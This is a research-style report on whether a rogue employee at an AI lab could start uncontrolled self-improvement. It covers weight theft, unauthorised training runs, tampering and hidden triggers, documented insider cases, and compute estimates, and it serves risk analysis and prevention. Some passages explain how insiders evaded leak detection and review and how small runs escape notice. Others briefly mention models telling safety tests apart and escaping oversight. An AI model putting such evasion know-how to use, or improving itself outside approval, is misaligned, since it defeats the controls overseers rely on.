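# Rogue insiders at AI labs: could one employee start uncontrolled self-improvement, and what would prevent it?

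## What a rogue insider could set off

A rogue insider at an AI company is a person with legitimate access to the company's systems, premises or secrets who knowingly uses that access for something the company has not authorised and would forbid. The person may be an engineer, a contractor or the chief executive. The fear is that one such person at a leading AI company could copy a powerful model, or use the company's own models and computers to build more powerful models without supervision. No employee is publicly known to have started runaway self-improvement, though employees have stolen AI secrets and, by some accounts, sabotaged training.

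Security specialists use the word "insider" in two conflicting ways. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who worry about AI, defines an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It also notes that the British government's authority on personnel security dropped a similar definition in 2023, and now counts anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This section uses the broader sense because it is more convenient. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, which at an AI company means the whole staff, and rogue insiders are the few who abuse it.

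### Weights, training runs and agents

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A training run is a job on many chips that creates or changes a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them using examples. The first stage of training uses the most computing power. In later stages, developers adapt the model to particular tasks and train it to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Because the refusals also depend on the weights, someone who can retrain the model can train it to stop refusing.

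AI companies use their models themselves before they sell them. This internal deployment often has fewer safeguards than the public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such early use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from late February 2026, about six weeks before announcing it. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. An employee may therefore have access to a stronger and less guarded model than any member of the public does.

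An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools, such as writing code and launching computing jobs. Agents can do AI research, but to do it well they need broad access to the company's code, training systems and chips. That access makes recursive self-improvement possible, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. He also reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and humans directing them. This falls short of the full definition because humans still direct the work. They do so partly because of the limits of what the models can do and partly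 because of company policy, which a rogue insider can ignore. Self-improvement becomes uncontrolled when nobody with authority is checking each new model or able to stop the next one.

### Three acts with different consequences

Discussions of insider risk often fail to distinguish three things an employee might do: steal a copy of the weights, start unauthorised work on the company's own computers, or alter a model or training run that colleagues rely on. The distinction matters for prevention because a cap on how much data can leave the network may stop theft but not unauthorised work inside it.

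Copying the weights puts the model beyond the company's control. According to Delaney and colleagues, whoever holds the copy can remove the safety training, misuse the model on a large scale or use it to automate AI research elsewhere. If the thief posts the copy publicly, nobody can undo the damage. Bengio and colleagues, writing about models that companies publish deliberately, note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but determined people will already have saved it or uploaded it elsewhere. The developer cannot fix those copies either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that the risk from released weights spreads internationally and irreversibly. If the thief instead gives the file to a single buyer or an intelligence service, police or diplomats could in principle recover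 it, though the company could never be sure that no other copy existed.

Two things limit what someone could do with a stolen model. They would need a great many chips to run it at scale, and more to train a successor, so the model could not start improving itself on a laptop. Its lead over publicly available models would also shrink with time. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models anyone could download. An unreleased model would have a longer lead, which makes it a more attractive target. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

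Unauthorised work on the company's own machines comes closest to the fear this section began with, because the company has already bought the chips. An employee might set internal agents to improving the current model, switch off the checks, and let each version help to train the next. Delaney and colleagues sort the harms from internal models into sabotage of AI research, direct catastrophic misuse (such as bioweapons and large cyberattacks) and theft of weights. Their scheme has no separate category for unauthorised self-improvement. It arguably should, because the serious damage, unusually, comes later. At first the company has only lost some computing time and acquired an untested model. The damage becomes serious if that model is capable and does something its makers would not have allowed.

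Of the three acts, this is the easiest to reverse if somebody notices early. The company can stop the job, delete the new weights and cancel the employee's credentials. This works only while the company still controls the machines, and an administrator may be able to take away that control. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists denying administrative control over parts of a city's network among well-known insider acts. It also mentions Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network. Stopping the job also no longer helps once the new system has attacked someone outside the company or sent its own weights elsewhere. The company then faces all the consequences of a theft, involving a model it never examined.

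Altering a model or a training run is the least noticeable of the three. Bengio and colleagues call this tampering, meaning secret interference with a system's development to influence its behaviour. Delaney and colleagues list possible targets, including the training data, the training code, the tests that decide whether a model is safe, and the AI systems that grade other AI systems. A tamperer might also plant a trigger, an input that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that insiders can do this more easily because they don't need an elaborate break-in first.

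A company that discovers tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the weights and repeat the training from there. That takes money and time, but the harder part is knowing what the person changed and when. If the altered model has spent three months writing training data for its successor, the successor may have the fault too, and restoring the earlier weights will not remove it. This is why Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time. Tampering can also make the other acts easier to hide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety work and oversight, so a person could quietly weaken the model that monitors the computing cluster.

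### Why an insider would do it

Official US guidance, as summarised by Pistillo and colleagues, covers people who act for personal benefit or out of a grievance, people who are careless, and people who believe their actions are righteous or harmless. Delaney and colleagues add people driven by misguided ideology and people working for a foreign adversary. Motive matters partly because it affects which act to expect, but the links suggested here are based on reasoning, since nobody has enough cases to measure them.

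The simplest motive for stealing model weights is money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on AI security, puts their possible commercial value in the billions of dollars. A thief who wants to sell the weights has a reason to limit how many copies exist, which leaves some hope of containing them.

Recruitment by a state or a rival company is worse. The same agenda describes governments seeking access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by placing people through deceptive remote hiring. North Korean operatives, for instance, have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside organisation recruits and directs them. They offer no figures, and they concede that the evidence behind much of personnel security is limited. Their judgement is still easy to believe for AI, because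 a government can supply the chips that a lone thief lacks.

Some people in the field think that powerful AI should be free to everyone, and an employee who holds that view strongly enough may see publishing the weights as a duty. Such a person has no interest in keeping the copy scarce, and nobody can reverse a public release. Others may think that advanced AI must come at once, perhaps because people die with each month of delay or because a worse group will otherwise get there first. They would see the company's safety checks as an obstacle and be tempted to start an unauthorised run. Employees with either ideology may show none of the signs that security staff usually look for, such as debts or unexplained foreign contacts.

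An employee who is angry about a dismissal or a lost argument over research is more likely to want to harm the lab than to profit. Sabotage is the obvious way to do that, but they can also leak a model.

A rogue insider may mean no harm. For example, a researcher who is sure that a new method is safe might start a run over a weekend instead of waiting weeks for approval. If the researcher knows that the company would forbid the run, this is still a rogue insider, however good the intentions. An employee who launches the wrong job by mistake is not one, though the damage could be the same. Overconfidence is hard to screen for because confidence in an unproven idea is close to what research labs look for when hiring.

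A whistleblower reports illegal or unethical conduct to managers, authorities or the public, while a rogue insider takes or uses the company's models and machines for a forbidden purpose. An employee who shows a regulator that the company skipped a safety test is a whistleblower, but one who publishes a model's weights to make the same point is a rogue insider.

### How the concern developed

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is an early statement of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked him what a good AI project would look like, and his colleagues published it, lightly edited, in May 2022. He graded projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental work, on six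 qualities. Two bear directly on insiders. Under "closure", an adequate project divides up its information so that people see only what they need. Under "opsec", or operational security, a project that is only improving has reached the point where "your little brother cannot steal the IP". An adequate one screens every member as if for a government security clearance, and runs its AI in a guarded server room cut off from outside networks.

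He wanted such strictness because he expected a period of at least a year in which a project would have an AGI but could not yet use it safely for the one task that mattered, preventing anyone else from destroying the world. Throughout that year, someone could "remove a bunch of safeties from the code", run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe. He did not specify who. The essay does not use the phrase "rogue employee", and most of its argument about secrecy concerns code leaking to spies, companies and the wider world. He was at least as worried about the people in charge. He thought an adequate board would not object if the technical leaders kept the means to erase the disks, in case the board itself suddenly decided to publish the AI. He stated the scenario, including the year-long window, as his own expectation and did not derive it, so the essay is better evidence of how the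 worry began than of how likely the event is. One reader, commenting under the name Ofer, pointed out that even a project with excellent security can lose researchers who resign and take what they have learned to a competitor.

In 2025, researchers proposing minimum safeguards for autonomous AI development described an unauthorised internal deployment in which harmful capabilities grew out of control on the developer's own servers. They were mainly concerned with AI agents, and mentioned "rogue employees" at the end of the passage as the human alternative to agents with misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend). In April 2026, a guide by Delaney and colleagues gave equal weight to misbehaving AI and human insiders, and asked companies to argue separately about the means, motive and opportunity for each. They expect arguments based on a lack of means to become invalid first,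 because models keep becoming more capable. An employee who wanted to build a stronger AI in secret in 2017 would have needed the help of a team of researchers, but one with enough capable agents might need only permission to run them.

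## What single employees at AI companies have done so far

Most insiders at AI companies whose conduct has become public took information. There are exceptions: ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of damaging training jobs, and twice in 2025 someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of a public chatbot. A jury has heard the evidence in only one of all these cases. Accounts of the others come from criminal charges, a civil complaint or a brief company statement, so they mostly give one side's version of events.

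### Stolen documents and secret recordings

The case that went to trial is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' chips, the software that coordinates them and the AI models they supported. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023.

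Ding took plans for the hardware and software used to produce AI models, not the models themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card that lets the machines exchange data quickly, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival with these documents would know much more about building a training cluster, but would still have to obtain the chips and train a model. Prosecutors put the theft at more than 500 files in 2024 and at more than 2,000 pages after the trial. At a later hearing, they counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The page counts may differ because only some of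 the pages contained trade secrets.

While he was copying the files, Ding was also arranging to leave Google. In June 2022 a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he spent almost five months in China that winter helping it raise money. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

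Google missed the copying for about eighteen months. It had software meant to detect confidential files leaving its network, but prosecutors alleged that Ding got past it by changing the format of the documents first. He also let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China.

According to the indictment, Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when it detected Ding uploading more files, this time from China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted what he took. He then downloaded the earlier documents to his own computer and resigned. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched its logs of his network activity only after learning this,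 and found the year of uploads, which nobody had previously had a reason to look for.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He did so partly because the uploads had ended months before the first good evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies. Chhabria wrote that even by late 2023 the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

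Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received a year less a day in total, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The US State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The prison term may not do much to deter an engineer who compares it with what such secrets might be worth to a new company.

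In February 2026 prosecutors accused three engineers in San Jose of stealing secrets about processor security, cryptography and other technologies from Google and other companies, and of moving some of the material to Iran. The charges do not involve AI models. Two of the engineers, the sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, had worked at Google before moving to another technology company. The third, Samaneh's husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked at a chip company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to an outside messaging platform, and her sister sent many more. Copies later turned up on personal devices and on work devices from the other two employers.

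Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had shared nothing confidential. Prosecutors allege that she and her husband kept using the copies they already had, and that over the following months they photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material from Google and from his employer. They also allege that she took about 24 photographs of his work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and that the photographs were opened on one of her devices there. If the charges are true, Google's controls worked as designed but did not contain the loss, because cancelling her credentials could not recover copies outside the company or stop her husband, who still had his job and his access. The law presumes all three defendants innocent.

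xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li is closer to the subject of leading AI models. Li joined xAI in early 2024 and worked on training Grok, its chatbot. In a complaint filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system on 25 July, after selling about $7 million of the company's shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. He resigned three days later. xAI said that it discovered the copying on 11 August while reviewing its security logs, and that Li admitted in a meeting soon afterwards to taking files and trying to hide it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also claimed that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars in research, but a company suing over stolen secrets has every reason to value them highly.

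Google took a year and a half to detect Ding's uploads, while xAI, if its dates are right, took seventeen days in Li's case. Better software may explain part of the difference. Li had also just resigned, which probably gave xAI's security team an obvious reason to check him. Ding stayed in his job for months after the main uploads ended.

The most recent case is still before the courts. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, is accused of planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder behind a television on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. OpenAI estimated that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room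 often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no permission to enter the room or attend those meetings. If he did plant the recorder, he needed only ordinary access to the building.

Staff identified a suspect after they found the recorder. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes further allegations from the criminal complaint. Before 28 September, according to the complaint, he used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and where its leaders sat, and somebody using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build an audio recorder. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the device, he allegedly went into the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found an unattended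 bag holding his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

Later court filings suggest that the recording went on for longer than two days before it was discovered. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's court reporting. If they are right, he could have been recording colleagues for up to four weeks. They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

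It is unclear why Alfozan wanted the recordings. As of October, prosecutors had not offered an explanation, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They did say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's original tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that he was about to become an American citizen. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail. Judge Alex Tse called the offer problematic and asked whether it would hold even at $10 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

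Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail but agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The only charge is intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence argues that prosecutors have found no new evidence of stolen trade secrets or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that they are still investigating. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

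American officials presented the arrests of Ding and Alfozan as matters of national security, but in each case a judge later found the evidence of work for a foreign government lacking. The proven motive in Ding's case is closer to ordinary business ambition. A foreign government may still have been an intended customer, and a later filing in the Alfozan case could change this assessment. For now, a security team that reads only the announcements will overestimate how much these cases reveal about foreign recruitment.

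### Leaked weights

None of these people is accused of taking a model's weights. In the closest public cases, someone leaked copies of weights that a company had handed out.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the files publicly within about a week. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved much like the models of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer, whom he described as over-enthusiastic, had leaked an older Mistral model.

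Neither leaker needed to break into anything, and neither is known to have worked for the company that trained the model. The leaks did limited harm because the models had limited capabilities. But the Mistral leak confirms that one person with a legitimate copy can publish a model's weights, and that the developer may learn of it from strangers online. A company that shares its weights with partners therefore has to count the partners' staff among its insiders.

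### Damaged training runs

ByteDance has made the only well-known public accusation that an insider sabotaged AI training. In October 2024, after rumours had spread online, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. According to an internal notice reported by Chinese media, he had altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and had told outsiders that another intern was responsible. ByteDance sued him that November for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

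The worst rumours were that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The true cost is uncertain, because ByteDance had reason to prefer a low figure and the rumours came from people who could not be held to account. The sum ByteDance sued for roughly indicates the losses it thought it could prove.

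The intern had a temporary post, but he was also the first author of a paper on image generation, written with ByteDance colleagues, that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, that December. Research teams want serious work from their strongest interns, so they give them the access to do it. A rule that gave junior staff less access would have conflicted with his team's interest in his work.

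ByteDance did not explain publicly how it identified the intern. Sabotage of this kind is hard to spot because training jobs often fail for innocent reasons, such as a faulty chip or a coding mistake, which engineers usually suspect first. The intern's alleged aim was fairly crude, since jobs that crash or waste computing time eventually attract attention. An insider who wanted a model to finish training with a hidden fault would try to keep everything looking normal, and no AI company has publicly described catching an employee doing that.

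### Changes to a chatbot in public use

The two incidents at xAI involved edits to a chatbot's system prompt and no training. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation, and the model treats it as guidance from its operator. Editing the prompt takes minutes and affects every user at once.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said publicly that an employee who had come from OpenAI had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed it. Whether this employee counts as a rogue insider depends on whether they knew the company would object, and Babuschkin's account suggests they may not have. The case is closer to a well-meaning researcher skipping approval than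 to a theft.

The second, more serious change came at about 3.15 in the morning, California time, on 14 May 2025, when somebody edited the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Over the following hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that the person had circumvented its review process for such edits. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

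xAI did not name the person, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change came from a junior engineer or from somebody near the top of the company. The two possibilities call for different defences. A second approver can stop an engineer, but a senior executive may be able to order the approver to agree. The incident also came only three months after the first one. If xAI had made review compulsory in February, with software that refused any edit until a second person had approved it, the May edit would have been much harder to make alone.

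### The cases compared

| Act | Insider and status of the case | Access used | What they took or changed | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Linwei Ding, Google engineer; convicted of theft, appealing | Documents open to him through his job | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | About 18 months | A later upload from China, then his appearance at a Beijing conference |
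| Secrets | Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, engineers at Google and other companies; charged | Their jobs at several companies | Files on processor security and cryptography | Unclear | Google's security systems |
| Secrets | Xuechen Li, xAI engineer; sued | His work laptop | Confidential files from the company that makes Grok | 17 days | A review of security logs |
| Secrets | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer; charged, awaiting trial | Entry to the building | Recordings of meetings and conversations | Two days for the recorder, perhaps four weeks for the recording | Staff found the recorder |
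| Weights | Employee of a Mistral customer; confirmed by Mistral | A copy that Mistral had supplied | An older model, posted publicly | Days | Users recognised the model |
| Training runs | ByteDance intern; dismissed and sued | His team's code and computing cluster | Colleagues' training jobs | Perhaps two months | Not public |
| Live model | xAI employee, February 2025; confirmed by xAI | Ability to edit Grok's prompt | An instruction to ignore certain sources | Unclear | Users read the prompt |
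| Live model | Unnamed person at xAI, May 2025; confirmed by xAI | The same, bypassing review | A political message in Grok's replies | Hours | Users saw the replies |

In the known cases, employees have taken documents and other information more often than anything else. This is partly because documents are easy to take, since engineers have to read confidential ones to do their jobs. It is also partly because these thefts are likely to become public. Trade-secret theft is a crime with established procedures for prosecuting it, and a company that wants to stop a rival from using its work has to go to court and describe what it lost.

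How long an insider's actions go unnoticed seems to depend mostly on who can see the effects. Millions of people could read Grok's answers, and the May change lasted for hours. Ding's uploads affected nobody's work and went unnoticed for a year and a half. An unauthorised training run would fall somewhere in between. Colleagues might notice missing chips or a strange job in the queue, but the public would see nothing until the new model did something outside the company.

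Incidents involving training runs and live products show that some AI companies have let individuals alter important systems without anyone else having to agree. An intern was allegedly able to damage his colleagues' training jobs for weeks. One employee was able to change how a widely used chatbot answered political questions, and three months later somebody did it again despite a review process. None of these people is known to have used their access to build a more capable model, which is much harder than breaking a job or rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

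The established or alleged motives fit the expectation that greed leads to theft and grievance to sabotage. Ding wanted his own company, and the ByteDance intern was reportedly angry about resources. With so few cases, the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Cases that never become public

The public cases include only those in which an insider was caught and the company or the government then chose, or had, to disclose it. Nobody knows what fraction of such acts companies notice, or what fraction of those they make public. If, for example, they noticed half and made a fifth of those public, the true total would be ten times the public one.

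Google found Ding's year of uploads only after he had uploaded more files from China and appeared at a public event under his own name. It might never have investigated a more careful thief who stopped in May 2023 and quietly resigned. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless people, and a company that tests its defences only against copies of these cases will be testing them against people who are easier to catch.

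Companies also have reason to keep quiet about a rogue employee, because customers, investors and recruits may think less of them. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but said so publicly only in October, when rumours had put pressure on it to respond. xAI explained Grok's behaviour after users had already seen it. A company faces no such pressure when the effects stay internal, and managers can dismiss someone without telling anyone why.

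Even cases that become public may take years to do so. Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access in August 2023, but prosecutors did not announce charges until February 2026. If that delay is at all typical, some of what happened inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026, when their models became far more useful for AI research, will not be public before 2028.

These gaps matter most for unapproved training runs, the main concern of this report. An employee who starts one on the company's own chips has taken nothing to a competitor, and there may be no victim outside the company and no obvious crime to report. A manager who discovered the run would probably stop it, speak to the employee and tell nobody else. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such runs are rare. It is better evidence that none has yet caused serious harm outside a company, because such harm would be hard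 to hide.

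## Judging how far one employee could take self-improvement alone

No employee is known to have started uncontrolled self-improvement, so an estimate of this risk has to start from what it would require. The employee would need a model good enough to do AI research, the computing power to run it and train its successors, software that lets many copies work as agents on long tasks, a way to tell whether each new version is better than the last, and enough time before anyone notices.

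### The model, the agents and the tests

At a leading company, the model is the easiest of these to get, because many staff already work with unreleased models. They also use the agent software every day. It is less clear how much research the agents can do with only one person directing them.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents have automated most of a company's research and engineering if giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company could meet this test while its agents still relied on the remaining staff for direction, and the leading companies seem to be somewhere near this stage. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according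 to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. METR's *Notes* summarises his argument.

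An employee who gets twice as much done still does only the work of two employees. To replace a research department, the agents would also have to choose the experiments, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to try next. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects some forecasts of when they will. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit from such expectations. But if any of these forecasts is roughly right, the need for human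 direction will hold back a lone insider for only another year or two.

An automated research loop also needs a score to improve. Capability is easy to score in programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Lermen notes that the best models solved about 20% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when it came out in 2024, and that several solved more than 85% by early 2026. But such scores can mislead. METR's *Notes* also describes a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found one on three measures but not on a fourth, which used a benchmark that allows only five attempts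 and no outside tools. An employee who trained a model on whatever was easiest to score might mostly make it better at those tests.

Safety is much harder to score. Lermen points out that researchers struggle even to define qualities such as not deceiving people or not seeking power. Recent models are also getting better at telling safety tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake. A rogue employee would therefore probably learn that a new model was stronger well before learning whether it was safe, if they tested for safety at all.

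### How much computing power it would take

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Nvidia's H100 chip manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A run of 10^23 operations, a thousand times smaller, would take about 2,900 chip-days, or about three days on 1,000 chips.

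Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can do up to about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If a job achieves 40% of that peak, each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second and the times fall by 60%. The table also includes the rental cost at an assumed $4 per chip-hour.

| Size of run | Chip-days on the older chip | Chip-days on the newer chip | Example on the newer chip | Rental cost on the newer chip |
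|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2.9 million | 1.16 million | 100,000 chips for 12 days | About $110 million |
| 10^23 operations | 2,900 | 1,160 | 1,000 chips for 28 hours | About $110,000 |

The larger run would stand out at any company because it would take 100,000 chips away from other teams for nearly two weeks, and those teams would ask why on the first day. The smaller run would use 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster for about a day, which is normal where researchers run experiments all the time. A company that looks only for unusually large jobs would miss the smaller run, so it also needs to know who approved each job and what the job is for.

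A new leading model needs computing power closer to that of the larger run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high, but he does not put the figure anywhere near 10^23. Lermen cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes ten halvings, or more than six and a half years. An employee who trained a model from scratch with 10^23 operations would get one far less capable than the model they could already use at work.

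A rogue employee could, however, start from a finished base model instead of training one from scratch. Developers improve base models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out how much computing power this took, so it doesn't establish that 10^23 operations would produce a similar gain. It does show that a company can't judge an unapproved run by its size alone, because a small run may start from a model that somebody else spent heavily to train.

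Running the agents also takes chips. If a model uses 100 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. A thousand agents each writing 1,000 tokens per second would need at least 200 of the newer chips, and probably several hundred, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. The agents' experiments would require additional chips.

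Clymer and colleagues set a danger threshold at the point where agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills. But they count anything below 100 times the computing power of a leading training run as little. If a leading run takes 10^26 operations, the upper limit is 10^28, which would keep about 317,000 of the newer chips busy for a year. AI systems could therefore cross the threshold and still be unable to improve themselves with the computing power that a single employee could use unnoticed.

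### Working inside the company or from a stolen copy

An employee working inside the company already has access to the chips, training data, code and tests. The main obstacle is other people, because colleagues want the same chips and some jobs need approval. Someone working outside the company with a stolen copy of the model has no deadline and no colleagues who might notice the work, but lacks almost everything else.

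Hardware is the largest gap. Many senior AI engineers could pay $110,000 for one small run from their savings, but very few people could pay $110 million for a large one, and self-improvement would take many runs. An outsider could do less even with the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than members of the public do. His figure is a rough guess, but the gap is clearly enormous.

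A thief who took only the weights would also lack the company's data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, which one newer chip could do in under three hours, and they judged the results on fairly easy tests. If the same holds for leading models, a thief would lack much of what made the company's progress possible.

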